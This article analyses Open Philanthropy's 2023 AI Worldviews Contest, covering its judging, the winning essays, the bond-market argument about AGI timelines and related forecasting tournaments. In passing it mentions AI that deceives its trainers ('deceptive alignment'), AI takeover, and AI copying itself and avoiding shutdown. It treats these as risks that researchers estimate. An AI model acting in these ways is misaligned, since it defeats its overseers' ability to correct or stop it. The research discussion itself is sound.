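The two criteria did not include correctness. The judges presumably tried not to let bad arguments persuade them, but an essay with a mistake that none of them noticed could score as high as one with a discovery. GiveWell, which also used its own staff as judges in 2022, gave 15% of the marks for accuracy of reasoning and 30% for the likelihood that an essay would affect its funding decisions. Open Philanthropy scored neither of these directly, even though it ran the contest because its grants depended on its beliefs.

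A funder can reasonably award prizes for changing its judges' minds, since it gains little from an excellent essay that repeats what its staff already know. But the value of an essay then depends on who reads it and when. If two entrants made the same good point, whichever essay a judge read first would change that judge's beliefs more. Schukraft acknowledged that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners.

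The criterion also undervalued confirmation. Someone who spent months checking Cotra's forecast and found it sound would have given Open Philanthropy useful information, but might have barely changed the judges' estimates. Vaintrob and colleagues had explicitly offered to reward authors who checked a set of arguments and reported that they held up.

Michael Cohen, who later won a third prize, suggested under Schukraft's pre-announcement that anonymous reviewers send their comments to authors, read the replies and then revise their reviews. Academic conferences often work this way. This step would have been an easy way to catch errors before the judges decided, but Open Philanthropy's rules didn't include it, so a judge who had misunderstood an essay might never find out.

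In 2023, nobody could check the essays against events. Question 1 might stay open until 2043. Question 2 might never get a clear answer, because surviving AGI would not show whether the chance of catastrophe had been 5% or 50%. Open Philanthropy could have asked entrants to attach forecasts for the next year or two, such as how well AI would do on particular tests by the end of 2024 if their argument was right. The results would have come too late to decide the prizes, which it planned to settle by about 31 August 2023, unless it had held back some of the money. But they would have made it possible to check later whether the essays that persuaded the panel also predicted well.

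## Did the contest change the funder's views?

The contest probably did not change Open Philanthropy's views much. On 29 September 2023, four weeks after the planned date, Schukraft announced six winners from 135 submissions. A day later he wrote in the comments that he "wouldn't interpret these entries as collectively moving our views a ton".

### The winning essays

These were the six winners:

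- First prize: Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* that long-term interest rates would be high if financial markets expected transformative AI in the next 30 to 50 years, and that they were low. (The EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that market prices reflect the available information.)
- First prize: Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejected an analogy behind the fear that AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead. Human abilities did so once people could pass knowledge between generations, but Pope argued that this depended on details of evolution that AI training does not share.
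- Second prize: David Wheaton put the chance of "deceptive alignment" arising by default below 1%. This is the scenario in which an AI behaves well during training only so that it can pursue other aims later.
- Second prize: Zach Freitas-Groff estimated the risk of catastrophe and AI takeover from reference classes, which are sets of comparable cases that give a starting probability.
- Third prize: Michael Cohen argued that AI trained to imitate people probably poses no existential threat.
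- Third prize: Alex Bates argued in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that forecasts of AI catastrophe look less alarming once the uncertainty in each step is taken seriously.

Of the six winning essays, only the one on interest rates was mainly about timelines. The other five concerned Question 2, which surprised Ted Sanders, whose own losing entry put the probability of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1%. He thought the judges must have found arguments about safety more interesting or more persuasive, and wished he had known this in advance. But the rules hadn't promised a balance between the questions, and the entries may have favored Question 2 just as heavily. Judging by their titles, about five of the 19 essays on EA Forum's list are mainly about timelines. If that proportion held for all 135 submissions, six winners picked at random would include one or two about timelines.

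The judges evidently didn't follow the forum's votes. Wheaton's prizewinning essay has 54 points on the same list, fewer than three essays that lost. Geoffrey Miller's essay predicting that a moral backlash would slow AGI has 145, Sanders's has 98 and Matthew Barnett's framework for forecasting AI from computing power has 96.

Schukraft cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning essays, and often found some of an essay's arguments much more convincing than others. He also asked researchers not to treat the winners as a guide to the best topics to explore next. Zach Stein-Perlman feared that people would defer to Open Philanthropy's choices anyway. He had read three or four of the winners only quickly, but considered Bates's method "doomed" and thought two other essays offered very weak evidence even if they were right.

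The dispute over Bates's essay shows why the caveats mattered. Bates combined survey forecasts for each stage on the way to catastrophe and averaged the results using the geometric mean of the odds. This is usually lower than an ordinary average when most forecasts are low and a few are high. If one forecaster says 1% and another says 50%, the ordinary average is 25.5%, but the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to about 9%. Stein-Perlman argued that Bates's headline figure should have been the ordinary average of his results, 9.7%. Jaime Sevilla replied that the geometric mean has the better record in forecasting complex events, and that an ordinary average gives too much weight to a single alarmed forecaster.

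Sevilla thought a worse problem was Bates's assumption that people's answers at different stages were independent. Suppose one forecaster gives each of two stages a 90% chance and another gives each a 10% chance. Their overall estimates are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. Averaging their answers at each stage and then multiplying the averages gives 50% × 50% = 25%. This method makes catastrophe look less likely because it separates the worried forecaster's high answers. The judges may have spotted this and rewarded the essay for something else, but they didn't publish their reasons.

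### What the judges disclosed

Schukraft made his remark about "a ton" in reply to Chris Leong, who had inferred from the list of winners that Open Philanthropy was now less worried about AI and asked by how much. Schukraft said staff held a range of opinions. He added that it was unsurprising that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the judges, because the contest was looking for the best challenges to their worldview.

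His answer doesn't rule out real changes. A judge whose estimate of the danger fell by a quarter, from 20% to 15%, could fairly say that her view had not moved a ton. Individual judges might also have moved in opposite directions.

His explanation for the sceptical winners is incomplete. An essay can also challenge a funder by arguing that it worries too little, and some entrants tried this. Greg Colbourn argued that doom is the default outcome of AGI. Marius Hobbhahn's *Disagreements with Bio Anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, which a commenter listed among the overlooked highlights, argued that readers who relied on Cotra's forecast should expect AGI sooner. Many forecasters have since moved towards shorter timelines. The judges may have found such essays less novel because Open Philanthropy's grants were already based on concern about AI.

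Shay Ben Moshe then asked whether any submission had informed a panelist in the ways listed on the contest page, such as moving a central estimate or identifying a crux, and if so, how. Ben Moshe added that it would be just as useful to hear that the contest had been less helpful than Open Philanthropy had hoped. No answer appears in the thread.

Open Philanthropy had some of the information Ben Moshe wanted in the judges' scores for belief change. It could have published the average score for each winner without naming any judge. Those averages would have shown which winning essays changed the judges' beliefs most, though not in which direction.

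The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that readers couldn't tell which points the judges had found useful, which had only clarified a disagreement and which the judges had rejected. He expected the authors' and judges' work to go to waste by default, because almost nobody would know what to do with it. He set up prediction markets on whether reviewing each winning essay would be worth his time, then read Pope's and wrote a response. He asked whether Open Philanthropy had found it useful, and said he didn't expect to review the remaining four unless he got unexpectedly good feedback.

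### The dispute over interest rates

Mowshowitz was particularly puzzled by the prize for *AGI and the EMH*, which he had already tried to rebut before the contest opened its doors to winners. Chow and colleagues built their case on a standard formula in economics, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, or the rate after inflation. ρ measures how heavily people discount the future, partly because they might die before they can enjoy it. The growth rate is g, and σ measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to scarcity followed by plenty.

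The expectation of either a good or a bad outcome from AI should therefore raise interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them rich or to kill them. Lenders then have less money to offer, and borrowers must pay more for it. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise the real interest rate from 3% to 31%. But the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022.

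Chow and colleagues also showed that higher real rates had tended to precede faster growth in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia. They acknowledged that their data points overlapped and they had run no formal statistical tests. Evidence on extinction risk was much harder to find, so they relied on studies of individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy.

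They concluded that either markets were right and transformative AI was probably decades away, or markets were badly wrong. In the second case, philanthropists should borrow cheaply and spend the money now, and investors could profit by betting that interest rates would rise.

The main objection is that an investor who expects AGI soon has little reason to make that bet. She can't spend her winnings if AGI kills everyone, and she hardly needs them if it makes everyone rich. She profits only if enough other people come to share her view while money still matters. She could instead save less and spend more now, but one person's spending barely affects interest rates, which depend on the savings of millions. Low rates may therefore reflect ordinary savers' views about AI far more than those of the best-informed investors.

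Sanders thought it was too strong to say that critics had "refuted" the essay. People with a great deal of money at stake were acting as if transformative AGI was not coming soon, and he saw this as at least some evidence that they were right. He had made a similar argument about AI companies in his own entry. Doubling the world economy would add roughly $100 trillion a year, or $1,000 trillion over ten years. A company with a 10% chance of capturing 10% of that would have an expected gain of about $10 trillion, yet nobody in 2023 was hiring or investing on anything like that scale.

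Another commenter, Daniel Eth, complained that the essay's conclusion was obvious, because investors hardly ever mentioned AGI and so clearly weren't expecting it. Barnett replied that it was still worth deriving precise predictions from an obvious theory and checking them. But he doubted one of the predictions, because investors who expected AI to bring longer lives, or who feared missing out on extreme wealth, might save more, which would push interest rates down. He said the essay had changed his own credences less than the informal evidence had.

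Later evidence supports Barnett's doubt. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bonds around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that led forecasters to expect AGI sooner, which is when the simple version of the theory predicts a rise. Investors may have come to expect slower growth or a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Or the gains from AI may go mainly to wealthy people who save much of their income, which would lower rates even as growth rises. Andrews and Farboodi could not tell which explanation was right.

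Still, a small fall in yields doesn't show what would happen if investors became convinced that growth of 30% a year was coming. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* accepted that exciting new products might keep extra money valuable even to the very rich, which would weaken the link between growth and interest rates, but still thought low rates were evidence that most investors did not expect AGI soon. Halperin still held this view in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded that March. By then the 30-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years, but he considered this far too low for markets that expected an AI-driven explosion in growth. He also noted that people in San Francisco were betting tens of billions of dollars on such growth, which makes Sanders's argument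 about AI companies weaker than it was in 2023.

The essay probably established that bond markets in 2023 were not pricing in explosive growth, but it gave much weaker evidence that this pricing was correct. Its prize therefore reveals little about how the judges' views changed, because judges who drew different conclusions from it could all have given it high marks. A judge who trusted the markets would have moved towards later AGI and slower spending. A judge who thought the markets were wrong might have kept the same timeline and concluded that Open Philanthropy should spend faster.

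### The tournament that won a separate prize

When he announced the winners, Schukraft also made a separate award of $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which no one had entered in the contest. He called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The award was larger than either of the contest's $50,000 first prizes.

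The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various threats to humanity. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and revised them. Nobody could wait until 2100 to see who was right, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast, and gave prizes for persuasive written reasoning. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

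| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The last two rows come from a follow-up survey that only some participants answered. They are close to the contest's Question 2, on which the panelists' credences ranged from about 5% to about 50%. The superforecasters' estimates were below that range, and the experts' were near the bottom of it. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone.

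Whereas the essays challenged Open Philanthropy with reasons that judges could examine, these tournament figures showed that careful people with good forecasting records had considered the usual reasons and remained unconvinced. How much this should count depends on whether their skill extends to events decades away.

The numbers themselves are open to doubt. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* discussed a separate survey in which members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller among tournament participants, who were more used to probabilities or had already formed a view. The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared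 with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out.

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

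This weakens the superforecasters' authority on AI timelines more than on AI risk. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear connection with how dangerous people thought AI was. Underestimating the speed of AI progress also explains only part of the superforecasters' low risk estimates. Among those who answered the follow-up survey, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 had been 0.225%. When they assumed AGI by 2070, their estimate rose to 1%, still well below the contest panel's lowest credence.

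### Eight weeks of argument

Few participants changed their minds during the tournament. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side substantially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and rewards for persuasion. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when events are too far off for a wrong forecast to embarrass them.

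In April and May 2023, while the contest was open, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive method. Open Philanthropy funded the project, and its staff helped find participants who were worried about AI. This was probably the project that Schukraft mentioned when he defended the contest's choice of judges. Eleven "concerned" experts and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, took part in eight weeks of reading, writing and talking to each other. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

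The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. These small changes were not all due to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said one reason was that politicians and the public had begun to take notice of AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The two groups understood each other's arguments and could summarise them well. Despite their different headline figures, they also made some similar forecasts. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance of some severe harm from AI in the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery, and the sceptics gave 30%. But the median concerned participant expected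 AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic not until 2450.

Participants also searched for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their views.

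If weeks of structured debate changed so little, it would have been surprising for essays of around 5,000 words to change the panel's views much. The small effect Schukraft described is therefore weak evidence that the essays were bad. It may mostly reflect how hard it is for people, especially those who have worked on AI risk for years, to change their minds about it by reading arguments.

### The funder's position since 2023

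Coefficient Giving remains worried about AI. In 2026 it was inviting founders to start ambitious AI safety projects, and its *Project Tailwind* page opens with "The world is not ready for transformative AI." The page gives no probability of AGI or catastrophe to compare with the panel's 2023 credences.

The contest also did not prompt Open Philanthropy's largest early grants to the Forecasting Research Institute. Schukraft disclosed that in December 2022, three months before the contest opened, Open Philanthropy had recommended two grants to the institute totalling $6.3 million over three years. Any later change in the funder's views would be difficult to trace to the essays, because its staff were also watching AI improve much faster than most forecasters had expected.
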